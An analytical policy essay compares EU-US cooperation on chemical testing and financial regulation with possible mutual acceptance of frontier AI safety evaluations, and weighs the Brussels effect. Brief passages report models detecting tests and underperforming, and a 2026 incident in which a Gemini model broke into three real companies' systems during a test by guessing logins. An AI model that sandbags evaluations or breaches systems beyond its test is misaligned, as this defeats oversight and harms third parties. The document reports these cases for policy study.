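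European reform has stalled too. The Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020 and then postponed it several times. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission will instead amend the law's technical annexes, which it can do without the Parliament. It could still ask for more data on chemicals sold in small quantities, but it appears to have ruled out a duty to register polymers, the large molecules in plastics.

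Enforcement is weaker than the phrase "no data, no market" suggests. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) cites a project in which inspectors carried out 2,603 checks in 29 countries and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration.

### What the TTIP negotiators tried

The chemical industry wanted TTIP to cover its products. The Food Packaging Forum reported that the main European and American trade associations had suggested that regulators exchange information on priority chemicals and align their classification and labelling systems. The EU's chief negotiator, Ignacio Garcia Bercero, said in March 2014 that chemical laws would not be part of the agreement.

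The European Commission's *EU position on chemicals* (2014) came out two months later. It concluded that "neither full harmonisation nor mutual recognition seems feasible" because REACH and the American act differed too much in their basic principles. The reform bill then before Congress would not have closed the gap, since it contained no general duty to register chemicals and nothing like REACH's permissions for dangerous uses. The Commission looked instead for cooperation that required no change to either system, and found four areas:

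- Regulators would consult each other on which chemicals to assess first and how to assess them. The US would also tell the EU about planned state measures.
- Both sides would apply the United Nations system for classifying and labelling chemicals more widely. It already combined earlier European and American systems, but in the US only OSHA, the workplace regulator, had adopted it.
- They would talk early about new problems, such as chemicals that disrupt hormones and the combined effects of several chemicals.
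- They would look for ways to share confidential data.

Sharing data was difficult. American agencies wanted full test reports from Europe, and ECHA wanted the exact identities of substances that companies had reported in the US. The Commission was unsure how far American law allowed agencies to give confidential information to foreign authorities. ECHA did not normally hold the full reports, because the companies owned them. The AI Office could run into the same problem. If a developer sends it only a summary of a biological evaluation, the office has no transcripts to share with CAISI, even if ministers have agreed that it should.

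Environmental groups disliked even this modest plan. *EU-US trade deal negotiations favour business interests over protection of health* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2014) quotes their complaint that a leaked draft chemicals annex closely followed the industry's agenda and would hinder stronger controls. The Commission had promised that each side would keep its power to decide, but it also wanted each side to comment on the other's planned restrictions, including those of American states and EU member states. Critics of regulatory chill worried about this sort of procedure.

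Officials got as far as small pilot projects, in which they compared how each side chose priority substances and how it classified and labelled particular chemicals. TTIP stalled before these could become a permanent arrangement. The negotiators had started from a difficult position because shared testing, the easiest large saving, had already been in place for more than 30 years.

### How Mutual Acceptance of Data works

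OECD members set up the Mutual Acceptance of Data system in 1981, partly to help trade. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* explains that different national requirements acted as trade barriers, and that duplicate tests wasted companies' and governments' resources. Chemical safety specialists have run the system since then, with little involvement from trade ministers.

Suppose a company in Ohio wants to sell a new dye in Germany and needs to know whether it damages DNA. Its laboratory follows a shared *test guideline*. A standard choice is the Ames test, which uses bacteria that have lost the ability to make a nutrient they need. The laboratory exposes them to the dye at several doses and counts the colonies that grow, since growth means a mutation has restored the missing ability. The guideline specifies which strains to use, how to choose the doses and what to compare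 the results with, so a laboratory in Lyon would run nearly the same experiment.

The laboratory must also follow the principles of *good laboratory practice*. One named person is responsible for the study and approves a written plan before it starts. Staff keep the original records, and someone who took no part in the study checks it. American regulators introduced such rules in the 1970s after inspectors discovered that a large commercial laboratory had faked results. The rules make fraud and carelessness easier to find, but they don't ensure that the experiment was well chosen.

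Government inspectors then visit the laboratory and audit some of its finished studies. Experts from other countries check how well those inspectors do their job, so German officials do not have to travel to Ohio themselves.

Once the laboratory has met these conditions, authorities in the other countries have a duty to accept the data, as the OECD explains. The duty comes from OECD Council decisions, which bind the organisation's members.

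Each government is free to decide differently. The EU might restrict the dye in toys while the EPA, using the same test results, leaves it alone. A government can also ask for a test that others do not require. The system therefore works under both REACH and the American act, even though the two laws are very different.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates annual savings of more than €309 million from all the organisation's work on chemical safety, of which the data system is a major part. This is 75% higher than the previous report's 2010 estimate of about €177 million, which used data from 2006 to 2008. The OECD runs the programme and produced both estimates, so it has some interest in a high number, though the 2010 figure at least deducted the costs of taking part.

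These savings are small compared with the possible harm from chemicals. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2016) cites an estimate that hormone-disrupting chemicals cost the EU €157 billion a year, or about €430 million a day. The OECD programme saves less than that daily figure in a year. The estimate is uncertain, and no single rule would remove the whole cost, but it helps explain why governments that share tests still want to make their own decisions.

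### A shared guideline for AI evaluations

To treat the pathogen evaluation like the Ames test, CAISI and the AI Office would first have to write a guideline covering everything that can change its result, including who counts as a novice, how long the volunteers get, which tools the model may use, and how judges should score the tasks.

It would also have to set the number of volunteers. Suppose 10% of people succeed with only an internet search and 30% succeed with the model's help. A study would need about 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. With 15 in each group, it would miss the difference more than two-thirds of the time, and the developer could truthfully report that it had found no significant uplift.

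An accredited evaluator would need biologists, people who know how to get the most out of a model, secure rooms for dangerous results, and access to the model with its refusals switched off. It would follow the rules for chemical laboratories by fixing its plan in advance, keeping every transcript and having an uninvolved colleague check the work. A company's own laboratory can qualify under the chemicals system if it passes inspection, so a developer's internal team could perhaps qualify too. That would save money, but inspectors would have to watch for pressure from managers who want to release the model.

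Someone would have to inspect the evaluators. CAISI and the AI Office could each inspect those in its own jurisdiction and observe the other's inspections, as the medicines regulators did. But CAISI also tests models itself, so a separate office would have to check its work.

Scientists could prepare most of this without ministers, and the network of AI safety institutes has already compared test methods. Only governments can take on a duty to accept the results, and a trade forum could usefully negotiate that duty. Article 55 offers a starting point in Europe because it requires developers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The American side is harder because there is no federal duty to run an AI evaluation. The EU would accept American results and receive little in return, except perhaps the use of CAISI's expertise. With chemicals, both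 governments demand data in some circumstances, so each gains when the other accepts its tests.

Such a deal would be easier to defend at home because the two governments could still make different decisions, and neither would have to change its level of protection to suit the other.

### Where the comparison with chemicals is weak

A dye tested in 1990 is the same molecule today, so a good study stays useful for decades. A developer may update an AI model several times a year, and users keep finding ways to improve the performance of old versions. A duty to accept AI evaluations would therefore have to cover a named version of a model and expire after a few months. Governments usually take years to agree on an OECD test guideline, which is far too slow for the tasks in an AI evaluation. They could put the slower-changing parts, such as control groups, sample sizes and record-keeping, in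 the guideline and let accredited evaluators replace the tasks as they become outdated.

Results also depend on how well the testers draw out a model's abilities. Toxicologists have partly solved the equivalent problem by setting a maximum dose. For substances that dissolve well and do not kill the bacteria, the Ames guideline sets it at 5 milligrams per plate, so the laboratory knows when it can stop raising the dose. Nobody has found an equivalent limit for testing AI models. One team may see no uplift, while another may find plenty after extra training or with better tools or instructions. A guideline can therefore require a minimum effort without guaranteeing that it will be enough to reveal what a model can do.

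Unlike the bacteria in an Ames test, frontier models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. They may then respond more cautiously than they would with a real user, or perform below their ability. Publishing the full test would make this more likely, because the tasks could end up in the next model's training data. Evaluators would therefore have to publish the method but keep the tasks secret, which would make their work harder for outsiders to check than an Ames test.

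All three problems make a reassuring result less reliable than an alarming one. If a well-run trial shows that novices do much better with a model's help, the other government has good reason to act on it immediately. If the novices fail, the model may be safe, or the testers may have missed something. Governments could therefore begin with a duty to accept each other's evidence of danger, while keeping the right to repeat tests that found none. Developers would save less than chemical companies do, because they would still face some duplicate tests. The AI Office and CAISI would risk less by trusting each other, because a mistake by one would more often lead to an unnecessary safeguard than to a missed danger.

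## Evidence from financial services

American and European chemicals regulators accept each other's test results but apply their own rules. In several fields, financial regulators have gone further and let a foreign firm follow its home country's rules instead of theirs, even though both sides rewrote their rules after the 2008 financial crisis and the new versions clashed. *Muscle Matters* (2025), a political science study, examines 22 cases across eleven areas of American and European financial regulation. In 2014, only six made it easy for firms to work across both markets, either because the rules were compatible or because one side deferred to the other. By 2020, 18 did, and the other four concerned hedge funds and credit rating agencies. *Muscle Matters* classifies the rules by judgement, and its data end while Britain, home to Europe's largest financial centre, was still applying EU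 rules. But a rise from six cases to 18 is too large for a few debatable classifications to explain.

### A forum run by finance officials

The main channel for transatlantic cooperation on financial rules is older than the TTC and has outlasted it. In 2002 the two sides began the Financial Markets Regulatory Dialogue, in which officials told each other about rules that worried them. According to FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, they renamed it the Joint EU-US Financial Regulatory Forum in July 2016 and added more agencies, including the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American derivatives, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The Forum's members aim to cooperate "as early as practicable" when either side writes a rule, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Improvements in US EU regulatory cooperation* (2016). Campaigners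 feared this kind of early contact in TTIP, but the Forum has attracted little of the same protest, perhaps because financial regulators cannot offer tariff cuts in exchange for weaker rules.

The US Treasury and the European Commission chair the meetings, but the agencies that write and enforce the rules also attend. In June 2026 these included the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the European Central Bank, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Joint Statement on the EU-U.S. Joint Financial Regulatory Forum* (2026). The topics included the use of AI in finance and a technical problem with failing banks. European authorities can convert a failing bank's bonds into shares so that investors bear the loss. If Americans hold the bonds, US law may require the bank to register the new shares first, and a failing bank has no time for that. The SEC committed to preparing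 a recommendation on a possible exemption. No rule exists yet, but the SEC has the power to write one, whereas a trade official could only have asked for it.

The European Commission's *Meetings of the EU-US Financial Regulatory Forum* lists 17 meetings from April 2017 to December 2025, under three American administrations. The Trump administration, which has never convened the TTC, has taken part in the Forum three times since returning to office. Neither body is based on a treaty. The most likely reason for the difference is that financial agencies on each side supervise firms that also do business on the other side, so they need to talk even when their presidents are on bad terms.

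### Why the US kept finance out of TTIP

The EU wanted TTIP to cover financial regulation, but the US Treasury refused. In January 2014 the Commission proposed a framework for regulators to work together on applying international standards. It said the goal was "not to define the substance" of those standards, according to a passage quoted to Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2014). EU negotiators also used access to European markets as leverage. They would discuss it only if the talks also covered regulation, according to a letter in which SIFMA (2014), a trade association for American securities firms, urged the Treasury to support including finance.

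Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew thought trade talks were the wrong place for financial regulation. At a House hearing in December 2013, he said that trade agreements create pressure to lower standards and that the people at the table were "not necessarily the right people", according to SIFMA's *HFSC Lawmakers Hear from Treasury Secretary Lew*. He preferred the G20 and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 had set up in 2009 to replace a weaker body. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for dangers to the financial system, coordinate more specialised standard-setters, and review whether members have kept their commitments. It cannot fine a bank or overrule a government, so its influence depends on members caring about a bad review. Lew's written evidence, *Testimony of Jacob J. Lew, Secretary of the Treasury* (2013), presented these reviews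 as a way to stop risk from moving to wherever regulation was weak.

Campaigners from both continents, including Americans for Financial Reform (2014), sided with the Treasury and told the negotiators that it was "highly inappropriate" to put financial regulation into a trade negotiation dominated by industry.

In *TTIP and the 'finance exception'*, Macartney and Jones (2016) consider three explanations for the refusal. Officials may have been coordinating elsewhere, or banks may have wanted to protect their home markets. Macartney and Jones favour the third, that American regulators feared losing their independence and having to lower their standards, because large banks seemed to have more influence over rule-making in Europe. Treasury officials told them this directly. Those officials have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as defenders of high standards, but their account fits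 the fact that many banks wanted finance in the treaty. By March 2016 Lew was telling Congress that the Commission had begun to accept the existing international bodies as the place for this work (Inside U.S. Trade, *Lew Says EU Open To Excluding Financial Services Regs From TTIP*). TTIP stalled later that year.

The two sides have since swapped positions. The Commission now says its digital laws are not up for negotiation in trade talks, while Washington wants to negotiate them there. Each government seems to distrust trade negotiators most when it believes its own rules are stricter. The US could therefore come to favour technical bodies for AI if it adopted strong federal rules.

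### Two laws for one trade

The hardest dispute was about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. Before 2008 banks made many of these contracts privately, and when some banks began to fail nobody knew who owed what to whom. In 2009 the G20 agreed that standard contracts should go through a *clearing house*, a company that stands between buyer and seller so that if one fails the other still gets paid.

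Congress put this commitment into the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and the EU followed with the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) in 2012. When a bank in Frankfurt traded with one in New York, both laws could apply. Each could require the banks to use a clearing house approved by its own authorities and to report the trade in its own format, so obeying one law sometimes meant breaking the other.

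Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC, wanted American derivatives rules to apply widely in foreign markets. Better Markets' *U.S. and Europe Do a Derivatives Deal* (2013) describes the transatlantic dispute as more about which regulator should be in charge than about the content of the rules. It puts the global derivatives market at $633 trillion. That figure is the total of the sums the contracts refer to, which is far larger than the money at risk.

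On 11 July 2013 Gensler and Michel Barnier, the EU commissioner for financial services, announced a "Path Forward". They agreed that regulators should defer to each other when the quality of the other side's rules and enforcement justified it. According to the published text (CFTC, 2013), some rules for contracts outside clearing houses were already "essentially identical", so CFTC staff would not recommend action against firms that followed the European version. If one side exempted a cross-border trade from clearing and the other did not, the stricter rule would apply, so firms could not avoid clearing by choosing the more lenient law. The only material difference the two sides found in their rules for clearing houses was how much money customers had to deposit.

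That difference took another two and a half years to settle. In early 2014, Brummer (2014) wrote that progress on derivatives had "fallen apart". Three financial industry associations had also sued the CFTC over the reach of its rules.

### Which margin rule was stricter?

A clearing house collects *margin*, a deposit large enough to cover its likely losses while it closes out a defaulter's contracts. For futures and other exchange-traded contracts, American rules required margin to cover a close-out period of at least one day. European rules required at least two days, so the American rule looks weaker on that comparison.

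The rules also differed in how they treated clients. Most clients reach a clearing house through a *clearing member*, usually a large bank or broker. In the US, the member had to pass on the full margin for every client (gross margin). In the EU, it could first offset clients' opposing positions and pass on margin only for what remained (net margin).

Suppose a clearing member has two clients who trade the same wheat future. One needs a one-day margin of 100 and the other needs 80. To convert one-day margin to two-day margin, regulators usually multiply by the square root of two, about 1.41. If each day's price change is independent of the last, the variance doubles over two days, so the typical size of a price move grows by a factor of the square root of two.

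| Clients' positions | One-day gross margin (US) | Two-day net margin (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Both gain if wheat rises | 100 + 80 = 180 | (100 + 80) × √2 ≈ 255 |
| One gains if wheat rises, the other if it falls | 100 + 80 = 180 | (100 − 80) × √2 ≈ 28 |

The clearing house collects more under the European rule in the first case and far less in the second, so neither rule is always stricter. For a larger group of clients whose separate margins total 180, it collects more under the American rule whenever netting would bring the one-day figure below about 127 (180 divided by √2).

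ESMA's *Review of Article 26 of RTS No 153/2013* (2015) compared the American and European margin methods on client accounts at one American and one European clearing house. The American method "typically (but not always)" left more margin at the clearing house. The comparison covered only two clearing houses, and ESMA called it preliminary.

ESMA also pointed out that European clearing members tend to collect two-day margin from each client separately and keep whatever they do not have to pass on. In the example, the two clients pay about 255 whichever way they have bet. When they have bet in opposite directions, the clearing house receives 28 and the member keeps about 226. This protects the member better if a client fails. But if the member fails, it is holding much of the clients' money, while an American clearing house would hold the full 180 and could move both clients to another member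 more easily. Which rule is safer therefore depends partly on whether a client or a member is more likely to fail.

Fabrizio Planta of ESMA said that "competitive considerations" were part of the reason for the American margin rule, according to Risk.net's *Esma official slams CFTC margin rules*. Risk.net's *EU net margin rules are riskier than US regime, warns CFTC* reported an American official's view that the European approach offered fewer safeguards when a client defaulted.

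### What the 2016 agreement settled

On 10 February 2016 Timothy Massad and Jonathan Hill, who had succeeded Gensler and Barnier, announced an agreement. They had a June deadline, because some European firms would then have to start clearing certain contracts and could use American clearing houses for this only if the EU recognised those houses. Recognition also lowered the cost to European banks of using them, according to the CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016).

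The Commission compared what the two sets of rules achieved. For clients' positions, it decided that gross collection made up for the shorter period, and accepted the American rule as it stood. For a clearing member's own positions, it insisted on two-day margin. Those positions sit in a single account, where opposing positions cancel out under either system, so one-day margin is always lower than two-day margin.

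*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377* (2016) set two further conditions. A clearing house needed a way to stop margin from falling too low in calm times and jumping in a crisis, when cash is hardest to find. It also needed enough money to survive the failure of the two members to which it had the largest exposures. The European Commission left out many American farm contracts because it judged that they served mostly domestic customers and posed a negligible risk to Europe. This spared American farmers higher costs and removed a politically awkward group from the dispute.

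American clearing houses could meet the conditions by changing their own rulebooks. The CFTC approves these rulebooks and can punish a clearing house that breaks them, so the European Commission could treat them as binding without asking Congress or the CFTC to rewrite a general rule. ESMA checks that the conditions are in each rulebook and can withdraw recognition if a clearing house stops meeting them.

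In March 2016, the CFTC carried out its side of the agreement and let European clearing houses registered with it meet many American requirements by complying with EMIR. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/822* (2016) then changed the EU's own margin rule so that European clearing houses may also use one-day gross margin for clients if, among other things, they know who each client is and recalculate the margin at least every hour. ESMA had warned that customers might otherwise move to American clearing houses to pay less. In the wheat example, a client group that used to pay 255 could now pay 180. ESMA considered the new option safe because the clearing house would hold all the money, but recognising a foreign rule had clearly put pressure on the domestic one. A government that accepted another country's AI tests could expect its own developers to ask for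 the same treatment.

The agreement covered only clearing houses that the CFTC supervises. Those that the SEC supervises had to wait almost five years for the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/85* (2021).

CFTC commissioner Christopher Giancarlo welcomed the agreement but thought the dispute should never have happened. In *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo on European Union Determination* (2016), he blames the CFTC's earlier leaders for overreaching and both sides for comparing their rules line by line. Giancarlo was a Republican criticising a Democratic predecessor's policy, but the margin example supports his complaint about line-by-line comparison, because an official who compared only "one day" with "two days" would have reached the wrong answer for many client accounts.

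### Insurance and the American states

In the US, the states make most of the rules for insurance, as they do for frontier AI. European *reinsurers*, which sell insurance to other insurers, complained about state rules on collateral. If a reinsurer in Munich expected to owe an Ohio insurer $100 million, state law traditionally required it to set aside the whole sum in the US, which an American reinsurer did not have to do. European negotiators could not bargain with fifty legislatures, and federal negotiators had no general power to speak for the states.

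The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Treasury and the US Trade Representative jointly negotiate a *covered agreement* with a foreign government on insurance rules. They must consult four congressional committees and wait 90 days after submitting the text, but Congress does not have to vote on it. The agreement must protect consumers to a level substantially equivalent to state law. A federal office can preempt a state rule only if the rule conflicts with the agreement and treats foreign insurers worse than American ones.

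The US and the EU signed such an agreement on 22 September 2017. US states would stop demanding collateral from EU reinsurers that met conditions on capital and solvency. In return, the EU would stop requiring American reinsurers to open local offices and would leave the worldwide supervision of American insurance groups to American regulators. States had five years to change their laws before preemption would apply. State regulators complained that they had had too little say in the talks, but in 2019 their national association rewrote the model law that states copy, and the states amended their laws by the deadline.

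This agreement is the strongest evidence in finance for involving trade officials, since the Trade Representative was one of the two negotiators. It also gave each side's companies something they wanted. But the negotiators could make a credible promise only because Congress had passed a statute seven years earlier giving them that power for one industry. They would need similar power for AI.

### Accounting standards and bank capital

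In accounting, a common standard came first and recognition followed. The EU required its listed companies to use international accounting standards from 2005. European companies that also sold shares in New York still had to recalculate their profits and assets under American rules, which was expensive and produced two sets of figures for the same business. In November 2007 the SEC voted to drop this requirement for foreign companies that used the international standards in full. A year later the EU accepted American standards as equivalent.

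The Transatlantic Economic Council can claim a little of the credit for mutual acceptance of accounting standards. The leaders who founded it in 2007 made this one of their priorities, with a target of 2009, but they were endorsing work that specialists had already begun. The SEC's staff had published a plan with the same target in 2005, and the bodies that write the two sets of standards had been narrowing the differences since 2002. American companies still use American standards, so the two sides have recognised each other's standards but not harmonised them.

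Agreement on a standard does not guarantee that governments will apply it. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on how much capital banks need to absorb losses, completed the Basel III package begun after the 2008 crisis. Members were supposed to apply the last parts from 2022, a date later moved to 2023. American regulators proposed rules in July 2023, met fierce opposition from banks, and did not finish them. The EU applied most of the package from January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks, because it did not want European banks to face tougher rules than American banks. At the Forum in June 2026 the two sides were still giving each other updates on Basel III.

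The Basel case is a warning for AI because the incentives are similar. Each government wants strong rules everywhere but fears that its own firms will lose business if it moves first. The Basel Committee's decades of experience and detailed texts were not enough to overcome that fear. Recognition has an advantage because a government can refuse to admit foreign firms until their home government has acted.

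### Why the regulators came to terms

In the 1990s European officials mostly had to accept American preferences on securities markets. *Making Rules for Global Finance* (Posner, 2009) describes a shift around the turn of the millennium to a "Euro-American regulatory condominium", in which the two sides managed conflicts together. As Macartney and Jones summarise the argument, American regulators became more willing to make concessions once transatlantic financial firms had grown and the EU had centralised its rule-making. Before that, they had little reason to bargain because European countries regulated separately.

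*Muscle Matters* extends this explanation to the years after 2008. Both sides gave their regulators new powers to decide which foreign firms could enter their markets and on what terms. Each then tried to make the other adapt, found it could not, and settled for accommodation because holding out would have disrupted markets that both depended on. The derivatives dispute follows this sequence closely.

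A rival explanation is that banks lobbied for rules that suited them. The industry did help settle some disputes, as *Regulatory power, post-crisis transatlantic disputes and the network structure* argues. But large banks wanted looser rules as well as compatible ones, and *Muscle Matters* finds that the rules stayed about as strict through 2020. This is evidence against the fear that coordination always lowers protection. It is weaker evidence on whether business pressure was necessary, since regulators might have let the disputes drag on if nobody had complained about the cost.

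International standard-setters also mattered. Newman and Posner argue in *Transnational Feedbacks, Soft Law, and Preferences in Global Financial Regulation* that non-binding international standards changed domestic politics before the crisis and brought American and European preferences closer. In derivatives, both sides had based their clearing-house rules on the same international principles, so the negotiators could narrow their differences to one main item. But the principles were not detailed enough to settle the margin question.

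### Which of these conditions exist for AI?

The US and the EU both have large AI markets, but they depend on each other less evenly in AI than in finance. In 2013, clearing houses in London wanted American customers and those in Chicago wanted European ones, so each side could hurt the other's firms and had its own to protect. American AI developers want European customers, but few European developers need anything from an American safety regulator, and Washington has no federal testing requirement it could offer to waive. Washington can cut Europeans off from American models, as it did in June 2026, but European firms cannot avoid that by complying with a rule at home.

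AI has not had a crisis like that of 2008, which damaged the US and EU economies at once and led the G20 to make specific commitments within about a year. The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 were far smaller, and governments drew different lessons from them. Even a larger disaster might not bring quick agreement. *The ‘ebb and flow’ of transatlantic regulatory cooperation in banking* argues that crises make cooperation harder, because governments fall back on their national ways of organising markets. After 2008 the US and the EU passed conflicting laws, and they did not reconcile their rules for clearing houses until 2016.

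The Financial Stability Board (FSB) can review its members because bodies such as the Basel Committee write detailed standards and national regulators enforce them. Canada's proposed technology stability board could copy the FSB's methods, but it would at first have few standards to check anyone against, because global standards for AI, such as the G7's Hiroshima code, exist only in outline.

The largest gap is that the EU's AI Office has no single American counterpart that could make the kind of exchange Massad and Hill made. The CFTC understood clearing houses, could keep a foreign one out of the US market, and could accept European rules in place of its own. For frontier AI, CAISI has the expertise, but the enforceable laws are those of states such as California. The AI Office has expertise and legal powers, but no equivalence procedure for frontier models.

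One part of the derivatives agreement might still work for AI. The Commission relied on clearing houses' own rulebooks, which American law made binding, and California similarly requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer could include the evaluations that the AI Office wants in its framework, and California could penalise it for skipping them. But unlike the CFTC, which approves rulebooks, California does not approve these frameworks, and developers can rewrite them, so the AI Office would have to keep checking them for changes.

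Coordinating AI safety rules would also require a way to compare results. Regulators could measure what each margin rule achieved, but nobody can yet say how much risk a biological evaluation removes. Evaluators could start by training a model to do well at a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one, running both governments' tests on it, and counting how often each test detects the ability. Even a comparison on a handful of models would be useful, since ESMA began with only two clearing houses.

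## Whether EU rules spread without a forum

Conflicting laws forced American and European derivatives regulators to negotiate. Frontier developers rarely face such conflicts, since a company that follows the stricter rule on each point will usually satisfy both EU and California law. Some people therefore see no need for a trade forum. They expect companies to apply the EU's rules everywhere because one set of procedures is cheaper than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this effect in *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) and expanded the argument into a book in 2020.

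### Bradford's five conditions

A shorter version of the article, *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), explains when one government's rules can become global through the market alone:

- **Market size.** Companies would rather comply than give up the government's market.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The government has the expertise and resources to enforce its rules, and can punish companies that break them.
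- **Strict rules.** It wants tougher rules than other governments do. A company that meets the toughest standard usually meets the weaker ones too.
- **Targets that cannot move away.** Shoppers stay in Europe when a product rule changes, whereas investors can move their money elsewhere.
- **Production that is costly to split.** Making one version for Europe and another for everyone else costs more than making the European version for all.

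Market size, regulatory capacity, strict rules and targets that can't move elsewhere explain only why a foreign company obeys EU law in Europe. EU rules spread worldwide when following separate rules in each market is legally impossible or too expensive. A merger can't go ahead in one market and be blocked in another, so the EU's decision to block General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell stopped the deal everywhere, even though American authorities had already cleared it. More often, the reason is cost. Dow Chemical decided to make all its products comply with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold them.

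EU rules spread *de facto* when companies change their behaviour worldwide but foreign laws stay the same, and *de jure* when other governments adopt similar laws. Bradford argues that *de facto* spread can lead to *de jure* spread, because exporters that already follow the EU's rules want their domestic competitors to bear the same costs. But she finds that foreign law often doesn't change.

### How well frontier AI fits

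The EU market is large enough for its AI rules to spread. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put the EU's share of worldwide AI spending at 5 to 20%. In Bradford's own counterexample, an EU directive on scrapped vehicles had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers did. The leading American AI developers are in the position of the Korean and Japanese carmakers, so EU rules are more likely to affect them than a Chinese developer with few European customers.

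Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly reminded developers on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could recall their models. He told the companies "to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each provider that received a questionnaire. Enforcement of EU privacy law is a cautionary precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 finding that 98% of the major GDPR cases referred to Ireland, where many American technology firms have their European headquarters, were still unresolved.

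The EU's rules are stricter than the American states' on most points, though California's are stricter about models that a company uses internally. Bradford anticipated that in such cases, a company that cannot separate its markets may end up following the toughest part of each law, and so meet a stricter combination of rules than any one government requires.

European users cannot easily move to escape the AI Act, and a developer cannot avoid the Act's duties by training its model in Texas, because they depend on selling the model in the EU. The last condition is harder to meet, since some parts of a developer's work are much easier to split between markets than others.

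### What a developer can split by region

Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish early from late "forking". A company forks early if it has to make a basic change, such as training a second model on different data. It forks late if it can change a setting at the end. Tesla forked late when it used a software update to reduce Autopilot functions only in Europe.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, including $1.5 billion from the EU, and a new EU rule requires a biological misuse evaluation that costs $20 million. The developer will pay for it because leaving the EU would cost far more. Since the developer has only one model, the evaluation produces safety information for users everywhere, including Americans, at no extra cost.

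Now suppose the AI Office also wants a filter that blocks some legitimate biology questions, and that the filter reduces sales by 1% wherever the developer uses it. That costs $15 million a year in Europe and $85 million in the rest of the world. If the developer can run a separate European setting for $5 million, it will switch the filter on only in Europe, so this safeguard won't spread as the evaluation does.

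Security, like the evaluation, is harder to split by region, because a company that keeps one copy of its model weights in a well-protected data centre protects them for every customer. Features and access, like the filter, are easier to split because a developer can check where an account is based. Bradford also warns that companies have a reason to invent ways of splitting a rule that is hard to split, and software companies are unusually good at this.

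Developers can also easily stagger release dates by region, and they have often done so. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU until July. Anthropic opened its Claude app to EU consumers in May 2024, about ten months after Americans and Britons got access. OpenAI released its Sora video generator in December 2024 and brought it to the EU at the end of February 2025. Apple's delayed iPhone features arrived in the EU in the spring of 2025, roughly five months after their American release. Meta went further in April 2025, when it released its Llama 4 models under a licence that denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models' image-reading abilities.

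These delays are weak evidence about frontier safety rules. They all began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and when companies gave reasons, they mostly cited privacy or competition law. The delays do fit the distinction between early and late forking, since none of these companies trained a separate model for Europe; they sold Europeans the same model later, or not at all. Outsiders also find it hard to check which models are on sale where. Cornelißen reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

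### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission could cite that sentence to argue that the duties cover systemic-risk models used only internally. A developer could reply that a preamble cannot extend the law to a model that was never on the market, and that the Act excludes research and development before release.

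Signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, so a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe has to start before the launch. But the Code is a way to comply with the Act and cannot widen its scope. If a company in San Francisco keeps its most capable model for its own researchers, the Brussels effect probably doesn't apply to that model, because the company has no European sales of it to lose.

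This gap matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests. After the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed login details. All three developers had signed the Code. A year-old voluntary code can't fairly be expected to prevent every accident, but signing it evidently did not keep their tests contained.

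### The 2022 forecast and the companies' choices

Siegmann and Anderljung concluded, while the AI Act was still a draft, that both kinds of spread were "likely" for parts of it. They were most confident about products such as medical devices. They were more tentative about the models behind chatbots because the draft did not yet cover them. They found a Brussels effect plausible for some large companies' general-purpose systems if the final law resembled a French proposal of May 2022, which concerned systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The EU instead imposed duties on the models themselves, so the forecast has not been tested under the conditions it assumed.

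Their reasoning can still be checked against cost estimates. They expected companies to apply risk management worldwide because most of the cost comes from setting it up. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. These sums are small for a frontier developer, which would save little by leaving out its American products.

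Companies chose publicly whether to sign the Code. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, including all the large American companies that Kroet had mentioned. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either.

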